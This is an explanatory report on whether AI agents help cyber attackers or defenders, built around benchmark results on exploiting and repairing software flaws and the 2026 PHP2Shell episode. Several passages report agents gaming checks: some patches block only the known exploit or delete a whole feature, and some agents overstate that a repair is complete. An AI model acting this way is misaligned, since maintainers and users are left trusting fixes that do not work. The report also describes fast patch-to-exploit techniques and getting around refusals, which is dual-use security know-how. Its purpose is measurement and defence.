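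The evidence about the experiment's result is indirect. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, by the blogger thezvi, summarised Anthropic's test results as showing that Opus 4.7 was ahead of Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it on cyber tasks. A successful reduction in cyber skill would produce this pattern, but so would an ordinary upgrade that improved only other skills. To tell which happened, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a version trained without the experiment, testing both on exploits and on patches. The experiment did not remove the model's ability to exploit software. In a test by Cheng and colleagues on smart contracts (programs on a blockchain that can hold money), Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview were the only models that could exploit one of the contracts.

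A developer can also intervene earlier by choosing what goes into the model's training data. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) recommends this because a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. It cites an experiment in which O'Brien and colleagues used a list of blocked terms to keep dangerous material about weapons of mass destruction out of a small model's training data. The resulting model was ten times more resistant to harmful retraining than models with the best safeguards added after training.

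Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data is harder for software than for weapons. Unwanted passages turn up in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents wastes good material. The paper addresses this by filtering individual tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. But a security patch shows both a mistake and its correction in the same lines, so a filter strict enough to hide how programs fail would also hide how people repair them.

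Zhuo and colleagues also argue that many attacks do not depend on remembered exploits, because a model that reasons well about code can work out an attack on a program it has never seen, and an agent can look up missing facts as it goes. They did not test this experimentally, but the rise in Opus 5's scores without security training suggests the same thing.

Unlearning methods are meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey of these methods, finds that researchers usually check whether the model has stopped giving the unwanted answers, while attackers keep showing that the knowledge is still in the model. It concludes that existing methods do not yet prevent someone who has the model's files from recovering that knowledge. Removal would be most valuable for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

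Because it is hard to list everything a model should forget, *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) proposes keeping only the abilities the developer wants and erasing the rest. The paper reports strong protection against harmful questions, including unfamiliar attempts to trick the model. This could suit a model with a narrow job, but a model that repairs software would still need to read code and recognise mistakes, which are the skills attackers need first.

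Developers could also train a fresh model to imitate one that has unlearned a skill. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites evidence that the copy can match a model trained only on harmless data. This might remove hidden traces of the skill, but it requires a new training run, and developers would still have to decide which skills to leave out.

The most promising skills to remove are therefore those least needed for repair, such as making exploits reliable and staying hidden. Attackers could still use the model to find and confirm flaws, but they would have to do more of the remaining work themselves.

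### The case for teaching AI to attack

Zhuo and colleagues think that defenders should instead build the strongest attacking agents they can. They argue that a human expert who spends weeks on one exploit has to choose a valuable target, but an agent can try thousands of small ones and make a profit even if it nearly always fails. Filters and refusals will not stop criminals who run their own models. Defenders who only look for flaws will not know which ones such agents would use, or how, and the best way to find out is to run the same kind of agent first.

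One proposal combines tests that cover every stage of an attack with agents that learn by practising in cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks. Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can immediately check whether an exploit worked. The agents would never leave the ranges, and auditors would have a record of every action. Defenders would turn the agents' discoveries into patches and tests, and use them to train separate agents that only detect and repair, which could then be released to everyone.

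Part of the proposal is now out of date. The paper, published in February 2026, called for special training because agents were then weak at such work. Two months later, Mythos Preview had much of the skill without that training. Defenders can now study an attacking agent without having to create one, and the remaining question is whether they should make it better at attacking.

The strongest reply is that they would gain little from doing so. Exploits help defenders confirm and rank flaws, but skill beyond what that requires mostly serves attackers. Opus 5 triggered flaws in almost as many open-source programs as Mythos 5 but produced far fewer complete exploits, so a defender can have most of the ability to find flaws without the most dangerous part of the ability to exploit them. Zhuo and colleagues could answer that a defender needs to know what the best attackers can do, and that tests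 with a weaker agent would underestimate them. This is a good reason to test the strongest existing models in isolation, but a weaker reason to train new ones for stealth or reliability.

Their plan also depends on containment, which they call unreliable when they criticise existing safeguards. They warn that restricted models can leak and that others can copy or rebuild them. An agent kept in an isolated range is harder to steal than one that serves customers over the internet, but somebody still has to guard its files. The ranges can also fail. Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It explained in its August 2026 risk report that it had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

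Zhuo and colleagues expect defensive agents that can detect flaws and find their root causes to be safe to release, but an agent that can detect an unknown flaw for a maintainer can also detect it for an attacker. Defenders could release finished patches and regression tests with less risk, because these address flaws that already have a fix and do not help anyone find new ones.

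## Given the same flaw, are AI systems better at exploiting it or repairing it?

Exploiting and repairing a flaw draw on many of the same skills, but an agent can still be better at one than the other. Since 2025, researchers have tested this directly several times by giving an agent the same flaw twice, asking once for an exploit and once for a patch, and counting the successes. Agents did better at repair in some tests and at exploitation in others, and much of the disagreement comes from how strictly the researchers judged the patches.

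### Five environments with unpublished flaws

Well-known flaws make poor test material because the exploit and the official fix may both be in a model's training data. Heldt, Turk and colleagues, in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), therefore built five test environments around flaws that had no public advisory or fix. Four use flaws that the researchers had investigated themselves, including some that they had reported privately and that maintainers had not yet patched. The fifth uses a protocol variant that they created for the test. The paper identifies the environments only by code name to avoid revealing the flaws.

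Each agent had three hours to produce an exploit or a patch. Fixed grading programs, with no AI judge involved, then scored the attempt between 0 and 1 and could give partial credit. A patch also had to preserve the program's functions. Seven combinations of model and scaffold did both jobs, and these were their average scores:

| Environment | Attack | Repair | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
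| ENV-A | 0.333 | 0.500 | +0.167 |
| ENV-B | 0.324 | 0.379 | +0.055 |
| ENV-C | 0.190 | 0.000 | −0.190 |
| ENV-D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 | −0.333 |
| ENV-D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 | −0.520 |

Attack led by 0.164 on average. That average is weak evidence about software in general, because the researchers used only five programs and chose ones they knew well enough to check the results. In a separate experiment with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in the same environments, removing one environment changed which side led. Repair led by 0.067 over 15 matched pairs, but attack led by 0.167 without ENV-A.

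The repair scores of zero in ENV-C and ENV-D0 are harder to dismiss. Agents made some progress on exploits in both environments. Telling them where in the code to look raised repair scores in the other three environments but not in these two, so finding the right place was probably not the main obstacle there.

### The calculation on 209 known flaws

Heldt and colleagues tested three systems on a larger sample of 209 publicly known flaws, all of them mistakes in how a program handles memory. The attack and repair tasks both started from the same crash report. An attack passed if the agent's input reproduced the observable signs of the exploit. A repair passed if the patch could be applied, the program still compiled and those signs disappeared.

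Each system tried to both exploit and repair all 209 flaws, so only the flaws where it did one but not the other affect the difference between its repair and exploit rates. That difference is total repairs minus total exploits, divided by 209. GPT-5.5 repaired 178 flaws and exploited 201, which gives (178 − 201) / 209, or −11.0 percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Exploited | Repaired | Gap in points | 95% interval |
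|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 (96.2%) | 178 (85.2%) | −11.0 | −18.0 to −5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 (79.9%) | 120 (57.4%) | −22.5 | −38.0 to −6.8 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 (77.0%) | 175 (83.7%) | +6.7 | −1.8 to +15.1 |

Flaws from the same project tend to resemble each other, and the intervals account for this. The interval for GPT-5.3-Codex includes zero, so its lead in repair could be due to chance.

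Even if the lead is real, it does not mean GPT-5.3-Codex is better at repairing flaws. In the same scaffold, GPT-5.5 repaired three more flaws and exploited 40 more. The two models' gaps between repair and exploitation differ by 17.7 points because GPT-5.3-Codex was 19.1 points worse at exploitation but only 1.4 points worse at repair. A company deciding whether to release a model may well prefer the one that is worse at exploitation, but that weakness would not help a maintainer who needs a repair tool.

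The same thing happened in the five unpublished environments. GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher at repair than at attack, while Claude Opus 5 scored far higher at attack. All three had similar average repair scores, between 0.217 and 0.233, but their attack scores differed widely, at 0.600 for Opus 5, 0.133 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.044 for Gemini.

Claude Opus 4.7 has the widest gap in favour of attack among the three systems that tried the 209 flaws. Anthropic had experimented with reducing this model's cyber capabilities. If the experiment had weakened attack but spared repair, one would expect the gap to favour repair. The comparison is only weak evidence, since Opus 4.7 also ran in a different scaffold.

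Some kinds of flaw were much harder to repair than others. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11. By contrast, in a separate set of cryptographic tasks, repair led exploitation by 0.596 in one environment and 0.204 in the other. One likely reason is that a programmer can often replace a weak cryptographic method with a standard one, while an attacker has to work out how to break the weak one.

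### What a passing test leaves out

A patch that made a video library refuse every video could count as a repair under the standard used for the 209 flaws, because it would stop the exploit and the standard did not require that ordinary videos still play. The count of 178 repairs by GPT-5.5 is therefore probably too high.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how much a stricter standard matters. Their benchmark, from September 2026, has 213 repair tasks in programs written in C and C++. The agent receives the code and one proof of concept. After it submits a patch, the researchers run three kinds of check:

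- They try variants of the proof of concept that trigger the same flaw in other ways. Their main method of generating these produced a median of 33 new ones per flaw.
- They feed the program harmless inputs and compare its output with that of a version they had repaired by hand.
- They run the project's own tests.

OpenAI's Codex scaffold with GPT-5.6 Sol did best. Its patches stopped the original proof of concept in 97.2% of tasks, stopped all the variants in 81.7%, and passed every check in 59.2%. Across all 11 agents, the average success rate was 83.1% when patches were tested with only the original proof of concept, and 45.3% when they had to pass every check. Testing with only the original proof of concept had therefore overstated the agents' success rate by a factor of 1.83.

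Shen and colleagues chose hard cases for these figures, flaws whose real fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so agents would probably do better on an ordinary sample. The cases also show what agents do when the mistake is far from the crash. For example, mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby, translates a program into simpler instructions and then runs them. One flaw was a mistake in the translation that caused a crash when the instructions ran. The developers corrected the translation, but an AI agent added a check at the point of the crash. The check stopped the known demonstration but left the faulty instructions in place, so a similar operation could still go wrong.

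Among the GPT-5.6 Sol patches that stopped the original proof of concept but failed the stricter checks, the most common failure was adding an incomplete check near the crash (41 of 81). Other agents wrote patches that changed the code's results or rejected legitimate inputs. One stopped a crash in a network analysis program by deleting the entire feature that contained it. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task only improved the best agent's score from 59.2% to 61.5%.

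People who review patches by hand reach similar conclusions. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes a review of 630 patches produced by ten combinations of model and scaffold. Reviewers read every patch that passed the automatic checks and found 145 that were wrong. Even for the best combination, about 20% of the patches that passed were wrong. The most common fault was changing the program's normal behaviour, followed by treating the symptom and leaving the cause.

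Stricter automatic checks would catch some of these, but the strictest ones compare each patch with a correct repair. Shen and colleagues had correct repairs to use. *DeepDiff* (2026) points out that none exists for a new flaw, and that a project's existing tests may never run the lines that the patch changed. A maintainer can compare the patched program with the old one, but a correct patch sometimes changes behaviour on purpose.

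Maintainers also can't rely on an agent's own claim that a repair is complete. In a sample that Heldt and colleagues audited, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 attempts on the unpublished flaws, and 9 of those attempts received less than full marks. The agents had usually run some test of their own and drawn too strong a conclusion from it, which the researchers do not call deception.

Asking several agents for a patch may help more. Team Atlanta collected patches from different agents for the same flaw and had a model choose among them. With few exceptions, the chosen patches were correct more often than the best single agent's on the hard cases, and three candidates gave most of the benefit.

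### When the attacker gets another turn

A patch that fails an extra laboratory check may still be good enough if real attackers never find the remaining hole. Heldt and colleagues therefore looked at whether other exploits still worked after a defending agent had stopped the first one. They tried at least one further exploit in 524 intervals between changes to the software, and one worked in 92 of those intervals (17.6%).

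The 17.6% figure shows that stopping the first exploit often leaves others working. It does not mean that 17.6% of AI-written patches fail, because some of the intervals come from half-finished work that the agent might have improved before submitting, and many come from the same session, so they are not independent.

In the same study, agents also competed against each other in turns. The defending agent changed the code, and the attacking agent could read the patch before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender moved first and changed the source code.

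The rules explain part of this score, which would otherwise mean that AI repair is almost worthless. A defender won only if the program compiled, resisted attack and kept its functions. If the patch broke the program, the attacker won without doing anything. The researchers examined the patch in detail in only five rounds, so nobody knows how many of the 115 wins were successful break-ins.

The rounds also ran in continuing sessions, with each side inheriting the code and mistakes of the previous round, so an early mistake could lose a whole series. Of the 117 rounds, 47 took place in ENV-C, ENV-D0 and ENV-D1, where repair had scored close to zero even without an opponent. The result from ENV-A is more worrying for defenders, who won only 2 of 49 rounds there even though it had the highest repair scores of the five environments.

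In these rounds, an agent working alone rarely met the full standard for a repair under this kind of pressure. In at least one case, as defenders fear, the attacker read a patch that had stopped the original exploit, and a later attack succeeded. But a maintainer would normally have a person review the patch before release, and the experiment did not include that step.

### Other tests of both jobs

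In most earlier tests, AI systems were better at repairing flaws than exploiting them. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. In the exploit task, the agent received a description of the flaw and had to produce a specified effect. In the repair task, it had to stop the researchers' exploit without failing their checks on the rest of the system. Agents had three attempts at each task.

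In May 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 57.5% of the flaws it was given and repaired 87.5% when it ran in Claude Code, a scaffold for programmers. In a plain scaffold that only let it type commands, the same model family exploited 67.5% and repaired 60%. OpenAI's o3 had a repair rate 42.5 points above its exploit rate in a programming scaffold, but 2.5 points below it in a plain one. Zhang, Ji and colleagues think the programming scaffolds helped with repairs because they include tools for reading and editing files, which are less useful for exploits.

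A month later, *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best scores on 200 flaws, both by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were 34.0% for repairing them and 18.0% for writing a proof of concept. But the repair task supplied a working proof of concept, which the agent had to write itself in the other task. The repair also only had to stop that one file from causing a crash. Shen and colleagues have since run GPT-5.6 Sol on an enlarged version of the repair test, and it passed 97.3%. Some of that rise probably comes from memory, since 22% of its patches closely resembled those the original developers had published.

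AI agents were clearly better at exploiting flaws than repairing them in EVMbench, a test on smart contracts that OpenAI built with the investment firm Paradigm. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% of the flaws and repaired 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives 71.0% for exploits after a revision of the test. OpenAI attributes the gap to the attacker's clearer goal. An attacking agent can keep trying until it has drained the money, which confirms that the attack worked. A repairing agent has to remove a subtle mistake while keeping everything else working, and no single event confirms that the repair is complete.

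The scores need some caution. The repair and exploit tasks cover fewer flaws than the search task, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench to test AI agents on smart contracts*. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed the data and found at least four supposedly serious flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. However, the repair rule was stricter than the one Heldt and colleagues used for their 209 flaws. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the exploit had to fail and the contract's original tests still had to pass.

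| Test | Date | Model and scaffold | Attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| BountyBench | May 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a plain scaffold | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| BountyBench | May 2025 | o3 in Codex | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| SEC-bench | June 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet in OpenHands | 18.0% (proof of concept only) | 34.0% |
| EVMbench | February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72% | 41.5% |
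| 209 known flaws | October 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 77.0% | 83.7% |
| 209 known flaws | October 2026 | GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 96.2% | 85.2% |

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public trial of automated repair was a competition run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems had about 143 hours to find and patch flaws planted in real open-source programs, with no human help.

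In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA first announced the final's results as 77% found and 61% patched, based on a count of 70 planted flaws that the organisers later corrected to 63. The earlier percentages still appear in Carney's slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*.

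The percentages describe all seven finalists together, so a flaw counted as patched if any one of them had patched it. A single system did much less; the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), found 28 flaws and patched 19, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The leading systems might also have done better with fewer breakdowns, since *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that two of the top three had stopped working long before the end.

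The competition did not compare repair with exploitation. A system could prove it had found a flaw just by making the program misbehave, usually by crashing it. Repair was also at a disadvantage in the count, because a system could seldom patch a flaw it had not found. Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 80% of those. The scoring favoured repair, though, since a patch earned three times as many points as proof that the flaw existed.

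The organisers tested each patch against the proofs of concept from all the teams, not only those of the team that wrote it, which is a practice worth copying. About 84% of the winner's patches were correct, against 32% for the third-placed team and 23% for the fourth. Zhang, Park and colleagues also gave the planted flaws to two simpler agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two reviewers read every patch that passed the automatic checks. They rejected 38% of those from one agent and 46% of those from the other.

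### What the gap between two scores means

Exploit and repair scores may not measure the same kind of success, even when both are percentages. The clearest example is GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored higher at repair than at exploitation on the 209 memory flaws but far lower at repair on smart contracts. The programs, tools and rules for passing differed between the two sets of tasks. Heldt and colleagues warn against treating a difference between their own task scores as a measured advantage for one side.

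A low attack score can also mean that the model refused. In BountyBench, OpenAI's o3 refused 14.1% of the time when it ran in Codex, so refusals may explain part of its apparent weakness at exploits. Refusals can lower scores considerably. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (November 2026), a ranking that combines proofs of concept with repairs and counts refusals as failures, gives Claude Opus 5.5 74.58% in an entry marked "CVP" and 55.36% in the ordinary one. The lower score understates what the model can do once an attacker gets around the refusals.

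Failure also has different consequences for attackers and defenders. An attacker whose exploit fails can usually try again or choose another target. A maintainer whose patch is wrong but passes the tests may announce that the flaw is gone, and users will believe it. So equal success rates would not put attackers and defenders in an equal position, even if users installed patches immediately.

With these reservations, the best agents of late 2026 seem to be better at exploiting a known flaw than at repairing it properly. The strongest repair results come mostly from tests that checked the patch only loosely. GPT-5.5 exploited 96% of the 209 flaws and scored 85% on repair, but the repair score would probably fall under the checks that Shen and colleagues use. The cryptographic tasks are a real exception, as are some ordinary flaws whose fix is short and close to the point of the crash.

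### Has repair gained on attack?

Repair has improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code had correctly patched 33 of 63 planted flaws from DARPA's final. In February 2026, the best combinations in Team Atlanta's test correctly patched about 45. Changing the model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scaffold raised the share of fully correct repairs in PatchBench from 42.3% to 58.2%.

AI systems' ability to exploit flaws has improved at least as fast as their ability to repair them, where researchers have measured it. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on EVMbench's exploit tasks, against 33.3% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released just over six months earlier. Anthropic's Firefox test also showed a steep rise in exploitation, but it had no repair task for comparison.

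On the 209 flaws, exploitation improved more than repair from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.5, with both OpenAI models run in the same scaffold. The number of flaws the model could not exploit fell from 48 to 8, while the number it could not repair fell from 34 to 31.

The comparison may understate progress in repair, however, because a test that only checks whether a patch stops the exploit misses other improvements in the patch. In PatchBench, GPT-5 stopped 96.2% of the original proofs of concept and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped 98.1%, a rise of about 2 points, while fully correct repairs rose by 16 points. GPT-5.5 may have made similar unmeasured progress. To settle the question, researchers would have to give successive models the same unpublished flaws, score the exploits as before, and apply the strict checks to the patches.

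## Does finding more flaws help attackers or defenders?

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so a wave of discoveries can make users who update slowly less safe for months or years. The events of 2026 provide a good deal of evidence about this effect. The same discoveries could eventually leave attackers with few flaws to exploit, but that is mostly a forecast, and it depends on how many flaws software contains and how many of them each side finds.

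### From fix to exploit

Working out a flaw from its fix used to be a slow job for a few specialists, which gave everyone else time to update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026) that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw from 2023, took about two weeks. Of 25 N-days that the security firm Mandiant examined in 2020, 16 took a month or more to exploit.

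Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much of this time AI removes. They gave several models 18 recent fixes to the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, and 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish. The models had to build a proof of concept from each fix and then, if they could, a full exploit. The two strongest did as follows:

| Model | Firefox: proofs of concept (of 18) | Firefox: exploits | Windows: proofs of concept (of 21) | Windows: exploits |
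|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |

Mythos Preview took about 12 minutes to produce its first Firefox proof of concept, just under an hour to produce its first exploit and roughly 12 hours to produce all eight. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had added the fixes for these flaws to its public code a median of 19 days before it released the version containing them. An attacker who started on the quickest fix to exploit as soon as it became public would have had an exploit about 18 days before ordinary users could install the fix.

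The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws, and Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those 14. It also built a full exploit for one of the flaws rated "unlikely". Companies that use such ratings to decide which updates can wait may now be delaying urgent ones.

These tests covered one step of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the code engine running outside the full browser, and the Windows ones are useful only to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. Attackers still have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But these limits also applied when specialists did the work by hand, and Xiao and colleagues think the shortage of specialists had slowed attackers down most.

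### Patches as raw material

Criminals have begun to automate this step. In September 2026, Google's threat analysts wrote that they had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By November they had found one on a server its operator had left exposed, according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). The program watched popular web applications for new patches, had AI models draft exploits from them, and ran the exploits with no human involved.

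The same server held data taken from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. It also held older break-in tools, so the AI-written exploits may not have been used to steal the data. The discovery does show that somebody thought the method was worth building. Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to study patches than to look for new flaws, because a patch confines the search to a small amount of code.

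In late August, attackers were already using two flaws in PaperCut's software for managing office printers as zero-days. After the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to build working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, the security firm GreyNoise tracked a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations, and it believes those attackers also used language models. In one victim's network, they gained administrator privileges within minutes.

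Well-run organisations usually take more than four days to install a patch. Xiao and colleagues use Microsoft's automatic update service as a fairly fast example. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines, and doesn't force a restart until the eleventh day.

Fixes may also be becoming more useful to attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing the kinds of flaws people discover, as well as the pace of discovery. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google* that the flaws AI finds are more likely to let an attacker run code on a machine remotely. Fixing such flaws is especially valuable, but once a fix is public, it is especially dangerous not to install it.

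Defenders have one small advantage for now. Agents that attack without supervision leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. This advantage could disappear as models improve.

### When a rumour is enough

Coordinated disclosure gives maintainers time to write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. It works less well if attackers can find the flaw from a vague hint. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what an unpublished security problem was about. That was enough for his AI agents to find the exploit, which he could have used well before the public patch.

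This is one person's account of one flaw, and nobody has published how often such hints fail to lead to a flaw. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because an agent told that a serious flaw exists in a certain part of a program can concentrate its search there and keep going, whereas an agent without that hint has no basis for deciding when to stop. According to the developer Simon Willison, the programmer also said that open-source projects' embargoes on new flaws appear incompatible with such speed.

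If that is right, maintainers face a harder choice about whom to tell. Telling more companies about a flaw early lets them protect their users sooner, but it also makes a rumour more likely.

### The PHP emergency

The largest test of this so far came in October 2026 and involved PHP, a programming language behind some 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, recounts that researchers found several worrying flaws in PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026, a team at the company Calif used AI to help build working exploits for two of them, which became known as PHP2Shell. Both flaws had been in the code for more than a decade.

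Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and months of confidential work followed. The plan was to give the fix to the largest hosting companies first and publish it on 21 October. The secret mostly held, but Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October. Whittaker thinks some skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. A leak seems more likely, because it would be quite a coincidence to independently discover decade-old flaws in the week before the fix.

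Mass activity began soon after the release, as one would expect if the patch had shown attackers where to look. For several days it achieved little:

- On 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Japan's banks went offline all the same.
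- On 26 October there was still no widespread exploitation, as SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses. A researcher at Perplexity had documented 35 successful attacks on his own decoy servers, which he had deliberately set up to make the exploit easy.
- On 27 October Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed exploitation, though its extent was unclear.

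A serious break-in then came to light. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) counts 25 servers and attributes the attack to a suspected China-linked group that used an AI-assisted exploit. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) counts 24 firewalls in four countries. By either count, the attack hit about two dozen machines out of tens of millions.

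The emergency partly contradicts what Anthropic's tests suggested. Although the fix was public and attackers worldwide had AI, most of them failed for days because these two flaws were unusually hard to exploit. But SC Media UK reports that the security company Trail of Bits had built an exploit that worked on ordinary server configurations, which it did not release. So the time from patch to exploit has not shrunk to hours for every flaw, and defenders cannot easily tell in advance which flaws will take longer.

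Nobody can say how much the early fixes at large hosting companies, the rush to update and the difficulty of exploiting the flaws each contributed to the good outcome. Whittaker credits the confidential process but adds that "we got lucky". In December, Irei was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) whether the industry had overreacted.

### Machines that stay unpatched

Two weeks after the PHP fix was released, nearly 30 million servers had not installed it, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Owners who had installed it needed a second round of patches. PHP also runs in equipment that few people think of as a web server. In a summary from the second week of the emergency, Sanabria lists twelve-year-old home routers, storage boxes and company appliances. He considered these low priority as long as untrusted networks could not reach them. This is sensible advice for someone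 with limited time, but it leaves the flaw unfixed.

For many devices, patching is impractical or impossible. A factory controller may run on a fixed maintenance schedule, and a medical device may accept software only from its manufacturer. Chauvin adds that some older devices have no way to receive updates, and that developers have abandoned some projects that many systems still depend on. Updates can also break things, and the standard example is a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024.

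Companies whose computers can be updated lag behind on security too. Murphy and Stone (2025) call them "trailing-edge organizations" in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given any staff security training in the past year.

Murphy and Stone think this neglect made some sense. Skilled attackers were scarce and risked arrest, so a small company with little to steal could reasonably expect to be left alone. Most companies increased their security spending only after being attacked.

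Cheaper attacks remove that protection. An exploit that costs $2,000 to build, the average for the Windows ones, would cost only $20 per company if it worked against 100 companies. If agents also do the rest of the break-in cheaply, very poor targets become worth attacking. Chauvin thinks AI intrusions might increase the cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

The companies can respond by updating faster. But Murphy and Stone think that updating as fast as today's best defenders would not be enough, because even those defenders set their schedules on the assumption that exploits arrive slowly.

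### From sparse to dense search

Over a longer period, finding flaws should make software safer if it exhausts the supply of them. Chauvin distinguishes between sparse and dense search to explain how this could happen. There has always been far more code than people could examine, so attackers and defenders each looked at a small part of it and seldom found the same flaws. He calls this sparse search, and it favours attackers because defenders rarely find the flaws that attackers have found.

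Fuzzers did little to change this, since setting one up for a new program takes a lot of work and much important code was never fuzzed. An AI agent can examine almost any program with little preparation. If defenders search thoroughly enough to find nearly every flaw, attackers will find few that defenders don't already know about. Chauvin expects defenders to benefit eventually, after a difficult 2026 and 2027.

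Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe made a more general argument of this kind in 2019. According to Murphy and Stone, Garfinkel and Dafoe found that extra investment tends to help the attacker when both sides invest little, and helps the defender when both invest a lot. The reversal follows from assuming that an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed and that an unchanging system contains a finite number of flaws.

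An example with invented numbers shows the reversal. Suppose a program has N = 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability p, independently, and defenders fix every flaw they find. On average, attackers then find N × p × (1 − p) flaws that defenders miss, which they can use against fully updated machines.

A machine that never updates is worse off than one that does, because attackers can use the flaws they find themselves, and published fixes reveal the flaws that defenders find. If there are N flaws and each side independently finds each one with probability p, then on average N × (1 − (1 − p)²) are found by at least one side. Attackers can use all of these, assuming they can turn every fix into an exploit.

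| Chance p that each side finds a given flaw | Usable against an updated machine | Usable against a machine that never updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 100 |

As attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, the danger to updated machines rises until each side finds half of the flaws, then falls. The danger to machines that never update only rises, so better searching on both sides widens the gap in risk between people who install fixes and people who do not.

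The middle column also shows that p may have to be very close to 1 before defenders are well protected. Attackers hold nine flaws at p = 0.9, the same as at 0.1, and one may be enough for an attack. Even at 0.99, there is about a 63% chance that they hold at least one. Protection improves sooner when an attack requires several flaws in combination, as many attacks on browsers and operating systems do.

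### When the two sides differ

The illustration assumes that attackers and defenders are equally good at finding flaws. If attackers find a share a of the N flaws and defenders find a share d, attackers hold N × a × (1 − d) flaws that defenders have missed. With N = 100, attackers hold 5 such flaws when a = 0.5 and d = 0.9, and 45 when a = 0.9 and d = 0.5.

In this formula, a better defender always leaves attackers with less. The rise in the first half of the table happens only because attackers improve at the same time. This is the argument for giving defenders a stronger model first, as Anthropic tried to do with Project Glasswing. It also means that defensive searching harms only people who can't or don't install fixes promptly, and anyone attacked between a fix's release and its installation.

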